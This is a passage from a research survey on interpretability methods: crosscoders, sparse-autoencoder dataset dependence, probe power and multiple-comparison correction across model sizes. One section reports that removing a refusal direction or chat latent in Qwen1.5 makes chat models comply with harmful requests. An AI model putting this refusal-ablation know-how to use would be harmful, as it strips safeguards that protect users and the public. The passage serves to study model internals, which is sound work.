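The penalties are equal, so the loss does not favour the more accurate description. The two-latent solution also leaves one latent free to represent something else. BatchTopK favours the three-latent solution because that solution needs only one active latent when both models represent the concept.

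### Testing the "chat-only" label

To test the label, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. For each chat-only latent, they find the number β that makes βfⱼvⱼ best fit the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model, then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near one means it is equally present in both.

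They then calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilds and the part it misses. A high ratio in the missed part indicates Complete Shrinkage, because the crosscoder has dropped the feature from the base model's reconstruction. A high ratio in the rebuilt part indicates Latent Decoupling, because other latents already supply the feature to the base model's reconstruction.

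Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and repeated the experiment on other pairs. They counted a label as false if the ratio was above 0.6:

| Further-trained model | False labels with the usual penalty | False labels with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67%) | 1 of 134 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (50%) | 13 of 97 (13%) |
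| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 235 of 246 (96%) | none labelled |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 58 of 59 (98%) | none labelled |

In the medical and reasoning model pairs, the starting model had been through chat or reasoning training, and nearly every feature that seemed new was already present in it. The Gemma chat crosscoder with the usual penalty also had 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had almost the same direction, which is another sign of Latent Decoupling.

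The chat-only latents from BatchTopK also had more effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's activation, ran it through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. They tested the 3,176 latents most specific to the chat model. Over the first nine tokens they measured, adding the most specific half reduced the gap by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. With the usual penalty, ranking latents by Latent Scaling identified the influential ones, but ranking them by the lengths of their directions did not.

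BatchTopK reduces false claims of absence, but it can miss real differences. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model takes priority over a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one. In the Gemma chat crosscoder, 979 latents had both ratios below 0.4, but only 134 were labeled chat-only. A crosscoder also doesn't show whether further training created a feature or only made an existing one active on new texts.

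Latent Scaling can itself miss a feature, because it searches the base model only along the chat model's direction. If the base model represents the concept in a very different direction, the ratio could be near zero even though the feature is present. This is less of a problem when the two directions are similar. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions.

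The models in each of these pairs have the same size and architecture. The crosscoder formula would also work for a small and a large model, because uⱼ and vⱼ can have different numbers of entries. Both kinds of error could then produce false "large-only" latents, and Complete Shrinkage would be a particular risk if features are weaker in the small model. Latent Scaling would not work without changes, because a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions has no counterpart in a space of 1,024. A researcher could instead train a probe on the small model's activations to predict when the "large-only" latent fires. If the probe succeeded on new texts, the small model would have at least a linearly readable form of the feature.

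## Was the search run on the right text, layer and token position?

A dictionary can be large enough and have a well-chosen L0, yet still have no latent for a feature because nothing in its training text activated that feature. An autoencoder learns only from the activations it receives. A feature that never activates in that text adds nothing to the reconstruction error, so giving it a latent would not reduce the error.

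### Web text and chat text

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied how Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat represents an upcoming refusal. They subtracted the model's average activation at the end of 64 harmless instructions from its average at the end of 64 harmful ones. The difference is called the refusal direction, and earlier work had shown that removing it makes chat models comply with harmful requests.

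They then trained two autoencoders on the same middle layer with the same settings, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training text. One learned from the Pile, which they use as web text, and the other from conversations with chatbots. It took more than 32 web-text latents to approximate the refusal direction better than a single chat latent did. Removing the best chat latent also bypassed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction. The closest web-text latent often fired on words like "bomb" and seemed to represent harm in general.

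A researcher with only the web-text dictionary could have reported that this small model has no refusal feature. The usual quality scores would have done little to reveal the mistake, since that dictionary still explained 75% of the variance on chat data, compared with 81% for the other dictionary. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text to get their own latent.

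They trained only one autoencoder on each dataset, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seed shared just 30% of their latents. A gap of 32 latents to one is probably not all chance, but a careful comparison of datasets needs several seeds. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have different directions, so there is more than one to find, although steering along any of them makes the model refuse more.

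### Dictionaries for one domain

If a search failed because the dictionary was trained on the wrong text, further training on the right text should reveal features it missed. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar web text, then trained an existing dictionary further on them. The resulting dictionary covered more of the rare physics words than the same dictionary trained further on general text, where a word counts as covered if it is among the ten words that some latent promotes most strongly.

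In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) left the general dictionary unchanged and trained a second one on text from one domain. The second dictionary learns to predict the general one's error, x − x̂, where x is an activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. With only 1,024 latents, about five of them active per token, it raised the explained variance in Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.46 to 0.73 on Russian text and from 0.57 to 0.72 on chemistry. It changed almost nothing on general text. The general dictionary had therefore missed a good deal of structure in the model's activations, though explained variance doesn't measure whether the model uses that structure.

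A researcher can look for such omissions without training another dictionary by checking whether a linear function of the activation predicts the reconstruction error. If it does, the dictionary has probably missed linear features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) applied this check to dictionaries trained only on medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained 15–20% more variance than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries, and their reconstruction errors were harder to predict linearly.

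A concept missing from the training text may still activate latents the dictionary learned for something else. In work on images, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that combinations of latents could detect an unseen concept accurately but cover only some of its instances. A researcher could easily mistake this partial detection for a weak feature in the model.

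The amount of training text matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the latents closely matched a latent in the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary was trained on enough text for its latents to stabilize.

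The same text can allow a better search in one model than in another. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries with different seeds and measured the share of latents that each pair had in common. For Pythia-2.8B, the share was 29% on text the model had written itself, 23% on text written by Pythia-1.4B, and 13% on a collection of instructions unlike the model's training data. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 71% on its own text and 69% on the larger model's. In five other models, though, ordinary web text gave results that were about as stable as those from the model's own text, or more stable. Broad web text may therefore be suitable for comparing models of different sizes, but instructions that suit a large chat model may work poorly for a small base model.

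### What silence on many tokens shows

Suppose a latent fires on each token independently with probability p. The chance that it stays silent on n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with silence at the 95% level:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Templeton and colleagues tested for dead latents on 10 million tokens, which gives a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷, or about one token in 3.3 million. This is too coarse for their largest dictionary, because a latent that fires once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing in the sample.

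The true bound is even weaker because tokens are not independent. A document that mentions a rare name once is likely to mention it again. If p is the chance that a document mentions the name at least once, Church (2000) estimated in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* that the chance of two mentions is closer to p/2 than to p².

Suppose that the 10 million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that a latent fires on 50 tokens whenever a document is about its topic. Silence then shows only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 documents are about that topic. The latent could fire on as many as one token in 67,000, which is 50 times the rate that the simple rule allows. Medical researchers make the same correction when participants come in groups. The formula in *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* divides the sample size by

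1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of a group and ρ the correlation within it. Here m is 1,000 and ρ is about 0.049, which again gives 50.

Testing on texts that contain the concept is far more efficient than testing on ordinary text. If a latent or direction doesn't fire on any of 300 independent prompts about accountants, it fires on fewer than about 1% of such prompts, however rare accountants are in ordinary text. But this doesn't limit how often the model represents the concept. Because of absorption, a latent could fail to fire on all 300 prompts even though the model represents accountants in every one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, similarly advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the detection was as well as how many patients took part.

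### Layers and token positions

A search can also fail on the right text if it examines the wrong layer or token position. Templeton and colleagues searched only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because they expected abstract features there. Within that layer, different latents were active at different positions in a prompt where John says he wants to be alone and the model must complete "John feels". A latent for wanting solitude was active from the word "alone" onwards, while one for sadness was active on "John feels". Anyone who read the activations only at "alone" could have concluded that the model does not infer John's mood.

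Similarly, the chat dictionary's main refusal latents in Qwen1.5 fire on the formatting tokens that mark the end of a request, after the harmful words. A search restricted to the words of the request would probably miss them.

Models of different sizes may place the same feature differently, so the location that worked in a large model is only a first guess for a small one. Layer numbers are unreliable guides when models differ in depth. O'Neill and colleagues used layer 20 in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model's 26 layers but only about halfway through the larger one's 42. This did not affect their results because they compared dictionaries for the same model, but it would be a serious flaw in a claim that one size lacks a feature. Matching layers by relative depth is better, though it assumes that both models do the same work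 at the same fraction of their depth. Token positions can also differ. Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break for its rhyme.

The safest approach is to search every layer and every plausible position in the small model. A known feature of a similar kind can indicate where to look. If "baker" is readable two layers earlier in the small model than relative depth would suggest, the search for "accountant" should include those earlier layers.

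### Correcting for many places

Searching more places raises the detection rate, but also the number of false alarms. Searching 24 layers at 10 token positions each takes 240 tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 12 of them will succeed by chance in a model without the feature.

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of tests, the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a version of the language model BERT with random parameters. It runs 300 film reviews through the network and tests many directions in every layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Without the correction, several directions passed the significance threshold.

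The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/240 ≈ 0.0002. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but makes real features harder to find. If a real signal is on average three standard errors from zero, a single test detects it 85% of the time at the usual threshold of 0.05, but only 24% of the time at the corrected one. Getting back to 85% takes about 2.5 times as many examples. A null result from a corrected search can therefore be much weaker evidence of absence than it looks.

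The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × k/m, where k is its place in the order, and accepts that test and all those before it. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted results are false. This suits a survey of many features. For a single feature, a researcher can instead use half the examples to choose the most promising location and the other half to test only that location, which needs no correction. The researcher can also shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole search each time, and accept the real result only if it beats the best result from at least 95% of the shuffled searches. Unlike Bonferroni, this accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers.

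None of these corrections removes signals that exist even in an untrained network, like those Heap and colleagues found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the model with random parameters and checking whether the trained model does better.

### Rare for the model or rare for the tool

Even a search of every location can leave it unclear why a rare concept has no latent. Let q₁ be the concept's frequency in the model's training text and q₂ its frequency in the autoencoder's. Ignoring false discoveries, the chance of finding a latent is

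P(latent) = g(q₁) · h(q₂)

where g is the chance that the model learned the feature and h the chance that the tool finds a feature that the model has. When the two texts are similar, as they were for Claude 3 Sonnet, q₁ and q₂ are nearly equal and only the product is visible, so a discovery rate of 50% could be due entirely to g or entirely to h.

Separating the two requires varying the frequencies independently. Researchers could invent several hundred concepts, such as fictional people with fixed biographies, and assign them at random to four groups before training a model from scratch. The percentages below are made up, to show how to read the result:

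| | Rare in the tool's text | Common in the tool's text |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the model's text | 30% have a latent | 90% have a latent |
| Rare in the model's text | 15% have a latent | 45% have a latent |

Making a concept rare for the tool cuts the discovery rate to a third (top row), and making it rare for the model cuts the rate in half (right-hand column). If the two effects are independent, the rate in the remaining cell should be 90% × 1/3 × 1/2 = 15%, so we can use that cell to check the formula. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether small models have fewer latents because g is lower or because h is lower.

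The design needs a fifth group of concepts, which appear in the tool's training text but never in the model's. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical model trained without Wikipedia and an autoencoder trained with it. The autoencoder might well learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style because that pattern helps to compress the activations. The essay argues that this would be a feature of the dataset and not of the model. Any latents for the fifth group would show how often this happens.

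Kissane and colleagues ran a partial version of this test by training dictionaries on the Qwen chat model and its base model, using chat text and web text for each. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so the dictionary's training text mattered more than the chat model's extra training. But the refusal direction always came from the chat model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the base model has a refusal feature.

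For an existing small model, researchers can usually vary only the text used to train the dictionary. They can add passages about the missing concept and retrain the dictionary with several seeds. If a latent for the concept appears, and none appear for invented concepts added in the same way, the original search probably missed a feature that was there. If no latent for the missing concept appears, its rarity in the dictionary's training text is no longer a good explanation, but sparsity or searching the wrong location could still explain the failure.

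## When does a failed probe count as evidence of absence?

A probe avoids several of the problems that make dictionaries miss features. The researcher chooses the concept and supplies labelled examples, so the concept's rarity in ordinary text matters little, and there is no pressure for sparsity. A failed probe can therefore be much stronger evidence of absence than a missing latent. Its strength depends on whether the probe had enough examples to find a weak signal and could detect the feature in the form in which the model stores it.

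### Training and scoring a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts, such as prompts that lead to "accountant" and prompts that lead to "baker", and saves one activation h from each. An optimiser then adjusts the weights w and the bias b until the score w · h + b predicts the labels as well as possible. The researcher tests the probe on held-out texts, usually by measuring its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

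In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, probes read the planted features more accurately than autoencoder latents did. An autoencoder has to describe the whole activation with a few latents, so it represents some features less accurately to reduce errors on others. A probe has a single target and can use any direction, including one that cancels interference from other features. But it can only find concepts that someone has labeled, and the labels have to match the distinctions the model makes, as the Othello example showed.

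### Older tests guard against false discoveries

Early critics of probing worried that probes succeed too easily. Barez and colleagues describe two responses. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, in which the researcher gives the inputs random labels and trains the same kind of probe on them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed judging probes by description length, so that a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

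Other critics, whose argument Braun summarises, pointed out that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input, so its success shows only that the property can be recovered.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives an example of a control task. For a task about the colours of objects, a small neural network used as a probe had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time in six models. The same kind of probe scored 88% to 99% with shuffled labels, so its apparent success with the real labels showed nothing about the models.

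None of these tests can show whether a failure is meaningful. A probe trained on too few examples will fail on both the real and the random labels. Barez and colleagues call it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded. This is too strict as a general rule, because by Bayes' rule a failure is good evidence of absence if the probe would likely have found the feature had it been present.

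### How much data a null result needs

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, calculate how likely a probe is to succeed in audits for social bias, where a probe is used to distinguish, for example, texts about men from texts about women. Most ordinary texts don't indicate the person's gender, so the probe has little signal to detect even if the model represents gender perfectly.

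In their two-cluster model, a share α of the texts carries the property. The activations of these texts form two normally distributed clusters, one for each label, with centres s standard deviations apart along the direction that best separates them. The remaining texts are neutral, with random labels and activations that form a cluster halfway between the other two.

To find the best possible AUC, draw one text with each label. With probability α², both carry the property, and the best probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With probability 2α(1 − α), only one does, which halves the distance between their expected scores. Otherwise both are neutral and the probe can only guess. Adding these up gives

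AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

The best probe then has to beat chance on a limited number of held-out texts. If a probe has learned nothing, its AUC on n texts, half with each label, varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). Hai and Li compare this with the AUC above and find that the smallest detectable share, when the signal is weak, is

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

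Here z₁ is 1.64 for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for a detection rate of 80%. For s = 2, the formula gives an α* of about 0.25 with 100 held-out texts and 0.025 with 10,000. Solving the exact law gives slightly higher values, 0.29 and 0.028. The exact law also gives the number of texts needed at each share:

| Share of texts with the property (s = 2) | Best possible AUC | Held-out texts needed |
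|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.92 | about 12 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | about 95 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | about 790 |
| 0.03 | 0.52 | about 8,600 |

These numbers are minimums, because they assume that the researcher knows the best direction. On artificial data, probes that had to learn the direction needed a share 2 to 2.5 times as large as α*. Cross-validation, in which each text is used for testing in turn, adds more noise. Hai and Li recommend about twice as many texts to allow for it. They also found that repeating cross-validation with five random splits and treating the results as independent produced false alarms 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%.

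### Underpowered or unbiased

Hai and Li tested the law on GPT-2 in four sizes, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for gender, race, religion and age. They used sentences such as "The woman works as a doctor" and neutral versions with "person" or "individual". When every sentence carried the property, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUC of 1.000. With 300 sentences, of which 30% carried the property, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the law's maximum of about 0.755. Across nine values of α, the law's predictions had a median error of 0.015.

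Both tests used the same models, so the drop came entirely from the texts. An auditor with a smaller or more diluted sample could easily have measured 0.55 and called the model unbiased.

Hai and Li's rule for avoiding this mistake requires the researcher, before any probing, to choose the smallest separation that would matter, measure α, and calculate how many texts the test needs. If there are too few texts, the researcher should report the test as underpowered, whatever the probe's score. If there are enough and the AUC stays below the detection cutoff, the researcher can report that there is no linear signal of at least the chosen size. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, this null result lowers the probability of a signal that large from 50% to 17%. An equivalence test is stricter because it requires the data to rule out an effect of that size.

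The rule is harder to apply to the accountant feature. An auditor can count the texts that mention gender, but nobody knows in advance how often a small model represents the coming noun. If it does so in one prompt out of ten, the labels "accountant" and "baker" are as uninformative for the other nine as random labels are for neutral texts. A researcher would therefore have to choose a minimum share of prompts as well as a minimum separation, and a null result would not rule out that the model represents the noun less often than that.

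### Does the two-cluster model fit real activations?

The neutral texts were close enough to the midpoint in 22 of the 24 combinations. But ordinary neutral text carries information about the labels. When Hai and Li applied their gender probes to neutral sentences about occupations, the probes separated stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. Their main experiment avoided this problem by giving neutral sentences random labels, which is not possible when auditing real text.

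A larger gap in the evidence is that the experiments on real models barely test the assumption of normal distributions. The separations measured on these sentences ranged from 8 to 40, and at such values the law hardly depends on s and reduces to ½ + α(2 − α)/2. The experiments therefore confirm how neutral texts dilute a signal, but the evidence for weak signals, such as the example with s = 2, comes mainly from artificial data that already meets the assumption because Hai and Li drew it from normal distributions. They report one check on a real model at a similar separation. After another language model paraphrased the sentences, the separation for gender in Qwen fell to 2.8, and the measured AUC was 0.984 against a predicted 0.977.

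The calculation works well for identifying searches that had little chance of success, since a test that lacks power under ideal assumptions will rarely have more in practice. It is less reliable for showing that a larger test would have succeeded. It also assumes that all the clusters have the same shape and that neutral texts lie exactly between the other two. Under these assumptions no classifier can beat the best linear probe, so the calculation doesn't cover features that only a nonlinear probe could read.

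### Encodings that a linear probe cannot read

A linear probe can miss a property that depends on a combination of facts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) placed two facts, a and b, each with the value +1 or −1, in artificial 64-dimensional activations. They then trained probes to tell whether the two values were equal. A linear probe got 50% right, and a quadratic probe, which can multiply values, got 100%. A linear probe's score has the form pa + qb + c. The average score is c for both the two equal cases and the two unequal ones, so no choice of weights can put both equal cases above both unequal ones. A quadratic probe can use the product ab, which is +1 exactly when the values are equal.

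Lee and Kondor found a similar pattern for subject–verb agreement in three small Pythia models. They first trained linear probes for grammatical properties of single words, then trained a second probe on the resulting scores for a subject and a verb. These are the AUCs of three versions of that second probe:

| Model | Linear | One product of two weighted sums | All pairwise products |
|---|---|---|---|
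| Pythia 70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The version with all pairwise products overfitted, with an AUC of at least 0.995 on its training data. The middle version succeeded, but Lee and Kondor took each subject and verb from different sentences, so no model had processed the two together, and the probe must have made the comparison itself. The experiment therefore shows that grammatical number is readable on each word, even in the smallest model, but not that the models have an agreement feature.

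A linear probe can also fail when features lie on a curve, depending on the labels. If a model places the days of the week on a circle, a straight line can separate any run of neighbouring days from the rest, so linear probes for "Wednesday" or "weekend" work. But no line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, so a linear probe for the days when a Monday–Wednesday–Friday class meets would fail, even though the model represents every day clearly.

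*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds such curves for many concepts, including temperature, and reports that moving an activation along a curve changes the model's output smoothly. Several linear probes together can read a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how a language model represents the mean of a normal distribution. The researchers trained one linear probe for each of nine values from 300 to 700, and the probes distinguished the values at every layer.

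Sentence structure requires a different kind of probe because it is a relation between words. A structural probe predicts how many steps apart two words are in the sentence's grammatical tree from ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖², where B is a learned matrix. No single direction contains this distance. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) lists polar and fully nonlinear versions. It also cites evidence that syntax probes generalise poorly to grammatical nonsense, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", so some of the probes' success may come from the meanings of words.

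Rare facts may be especially likely to have nonlinear encodings. Lee and colleagues describe work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which a linear function could map a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive, although the models had learned both relations well. Linear maps tended to work for pairs that often occurred together in the training text. If this holds more widely, linear probes are most likely to miss rare concepts, which are also the ones a small model is most likely to lack.

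Even a feature with its own direction can be hard for a linear probe to detect. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that superposition can turn a simple boundary between two concepts into a complicated one in the activations. A linear probe may therefore work on familiar combinations of features but fail on new ones. For example, a probe trained on texts where features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3 occur together may fail on texts that combine features 1 and 3, even though the feature it was trained to detect is still there.

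Preprocessing can also cause a false null. Researchers often keep only the directions along which activations vary most, as in the search for secret numbers in OLMo models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested whether probes could tell which of ten languages a word came from. In middle layers of several models, a probe on the directions that held 98% of the variance did no better than chance, while a probe on the full activation was at least 96% accurate. In the smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, the probe on the high-variance directions was still at least 77% accurate. Researchers who used only those directions could have concluded that the small model represents which language a word comes from and the larger ones do not.

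### What a stronger probe costs

The usual next step after a linear probe fails is an MLP probe, which adds a hidden layer and can read many curved and combined features. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes predicted from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, an MLP probe reached an AUC of 0.76 and a linear probe 0.64. When the probes predicted the model's success rate instead, high reasoning lowered the performance of the MLP probes more than that of the linear ones.

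A flexible probe also needs more data than a linear one. Hai and Li compared three kinds of probe in 72 settings with 300 texts each. The linear probe detected the attribute in 69 settings, an MLP in 53, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary in 46. With so few texts, a more flexible probe would have produced more false nulls than the linear one.

With enough data, a stronger probe is less likely to miss a feature but more likely to compute the property on its own. Researchers should therefore report the strongest well-trained probe that fails when they claim that a feature is absent, and look for the weakest probe that succeeds when they claim that it is present. If a linear probe fails and an MLP probe passes its control task, the study should report that the information is recoverable but not linearly readable.

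*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) applies this check to its own null result. In late layers, a linear probe for contradictions had an error rate of 86.1%, and an MLP probe with 128 hidden units had one of 83.4%. The small improvement makes a simple nonlinear encoding less likely. The paper still lists other explanations, including that unrelated activity masked the signal or that the signal had spread over many directions. These error rates also have to be compared with chance. In a test with two equally common classes, an error rate of 86% would mean that the probe separates the classes well but with the labels reversed.

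Even an MLP probe can miss some information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested 72 combinations of model and task. In 61 of them, the researchers could read the answer by applying the model's own output layer to an earlier activation. Five more required an MLP probe. In another five, no method could read the answer, although adding a vector for the task made the model answer correctly 46% to 90% of the time. These five are not clear cases of a missed feature, because the vector may only specify the task, leaving later layers to compute the answer.

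### Probing a narrower model

Small models have fewer dimensions, so their feature directions overlap more. Suppose the centres of the accountant and baker clusters are 0.3 apart, and each text also activates 100 other features of strength 1, which point in random directions and vary from text to text. Their interference has a standard deviation of about √(100/d), so the separation is 1.9 standard deviations in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.96 in one with 1,024. Under the exact law, the test needs about 850 held-out texts for the larger model and 3,000 for the smaller one if a tenth of the texts carry the property. A test with enough power in the larger model can therefore have far too little in the smaller one.

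Hai and Li found that separation increased with model size in the GPT-2 family, rising from 10 in the smallest model to 19 in the largest for gender, and from 19 to 40 for age. But size isn't the only influence, since Qwen, with 7 billion parameters, had a separation of only 8 for gender. All these values are high enough that the differences would hardly affect a probe's results, though such differences would matter for weak features.

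Interference affects linear probes more than it affects the best nonlinear methods. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if a model has a million features and 100 are active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. With 1,024 dimensions, the same formulas allow about 110 active features for nonlinear recovery and about 16 for linear recovery. The formulas leave out constant factors, and the linear one covers even the worst combinations of features, so the gap between the two numbers is more meaningful than either number alone. On Pythia-70M, probes on the raw activations classified texts less well than a method that worked out the active features separately for each text, which is some sign of the gap in practice.

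A probe on a narrow model has fewer weights to learn, with a quarter as many for 1,024 dimensions as for 4,096. It therefore overfits less when there are few labelled texts, which can offset some of the loss from interference.

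## What can a comparison across model sizes show?

A probe can need several times as many texts to find a feature in a narrow model as in a wide one, even if the feature is equally strong in both. So if a probe fails in the small model and succeeds in the large one, that doesn't show that the feature differs between them. A dose-response check across several sizes is more informative.

Epidemiologists use the same reasoning. In 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal, including a "biological gradient", or dose-response relationship. His example was that deaths from lung cancer rise steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked each day, which is stronger evidence than a difference between smokers and non-smokers. For language models, the dose is model size or concept frequency, and the response is the measured strength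 of the feature.

One weakness of the analogy is that tools for finding features may work much better on large models than on small ones, while doctors can diagnose lung cancer about as well in light smokers as in heavy ones.

### Different causes, same curve

Suppose that a feature adds a signal of strength s to the activation, and that interference from 100 other features has a standard deviation of √(100/d) in a model with d dimensions. The search reports the feature if the signal is at least four times the interference. The table gives this ratio for four model widths, with invented strengths:

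| Strength of the feature, from the narrowest model to the widest | d = 512 | d = 1,024 | d = 2,048 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent below a certain size (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 4.5 (found) | 6.4 (found) |
| Weaker in small models (0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 (found) |
| Equally strong in all (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 (found) | 6.4 (found) |

A search can fail in the two smaller models and succeed in the two larger ones whether the feature is absent from the smaller models or equally strong in all four. Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting the ratios themselves, or by searching the smaller models for a feature they know is there. If the known feature also falls below the threshold, the failure to find the other one is only weak evidence that it is absent.

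### What to hold fixed

A comparison across sizes is only informative about size if little else changes:

- Model family. In Hai and Li's experiments, gender was harder to separate in Qwen than in much smaller GPT-2 models.
- Training data and number of training tokens. Otherwise the larger model may simply have seen the concept more often.
- Relative depth of the layer.
- Size of the tool relative to the model's width.
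- Number of tokens used to train the tool.
- Quality of the tool's reconstruction.

Some of these conflict. The Qwen-3 transcoders have the same number of latents at every model size, which is 160 per dimension in the smallest model and 32 in the largest. Keeping the ratio constant would give the smallest model far fewer latents than the largest. The right choice depends on how the number of features grows with width, which nobody knows, so it is safest to try both.

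The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders vary more between seeds than ReLU autoencoders with the usual penalty, even at the same sparsity. A difference between two model sizes means little unless it is larger than the difference between two seeds.

Models of different sizes reach different losses even when trained on the same text, so researchers can match them by loss instead of by amount of training text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese. Models with the same loss scored about the same on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size. A researcher could compare a finished small model with an early checkpoint of a large one at the same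 loss. If only the small model lacks the feature, its size is a more plausible cause than its stage of training. Such cases probably exist for rare concepts, since the smaller models in the OLMo experiment did worse on the rarest task even at equal loss on ordinary text.

### Correcting with positive controls

Positive controls can show how much of a trend comes from the tool. Suppose that a search finds 10%, 30% and 60% of a list of concepts in three models of increasing size. The same search also looks for control features that are known to be present in all three. If no result is a false positive, the share found equals the share present times the detection rate, so dividing by the detection rate gives the share present:

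| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts found | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Controls found | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Estimated share of concepts present | 50% | 60% | 67% |

The search found six times as many concepts in the large model as in the small one, but the estimated share of concepts present is only a third higher, so most of the apparent growth came from the tool detecting concepts more reliably in the large model.

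This correction assumes that there are no false positives. If the search also reports a share F of the concepts that a model lacks, the estimate becomes

share present = (share found − F) / (detection rate − F)

With F at 5%, the estimates are 33%, 56% and 65%, so the share present nearly doubles from the small model to the large one. Researchers can estimate F by searching for concepts that a model had no chance to learn. Barez and colleagues describe 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers removed a topic from the training text, and which did not learn it. If a search reported the topic's specialised concepts in such a model, those reports would probably be false alarms.

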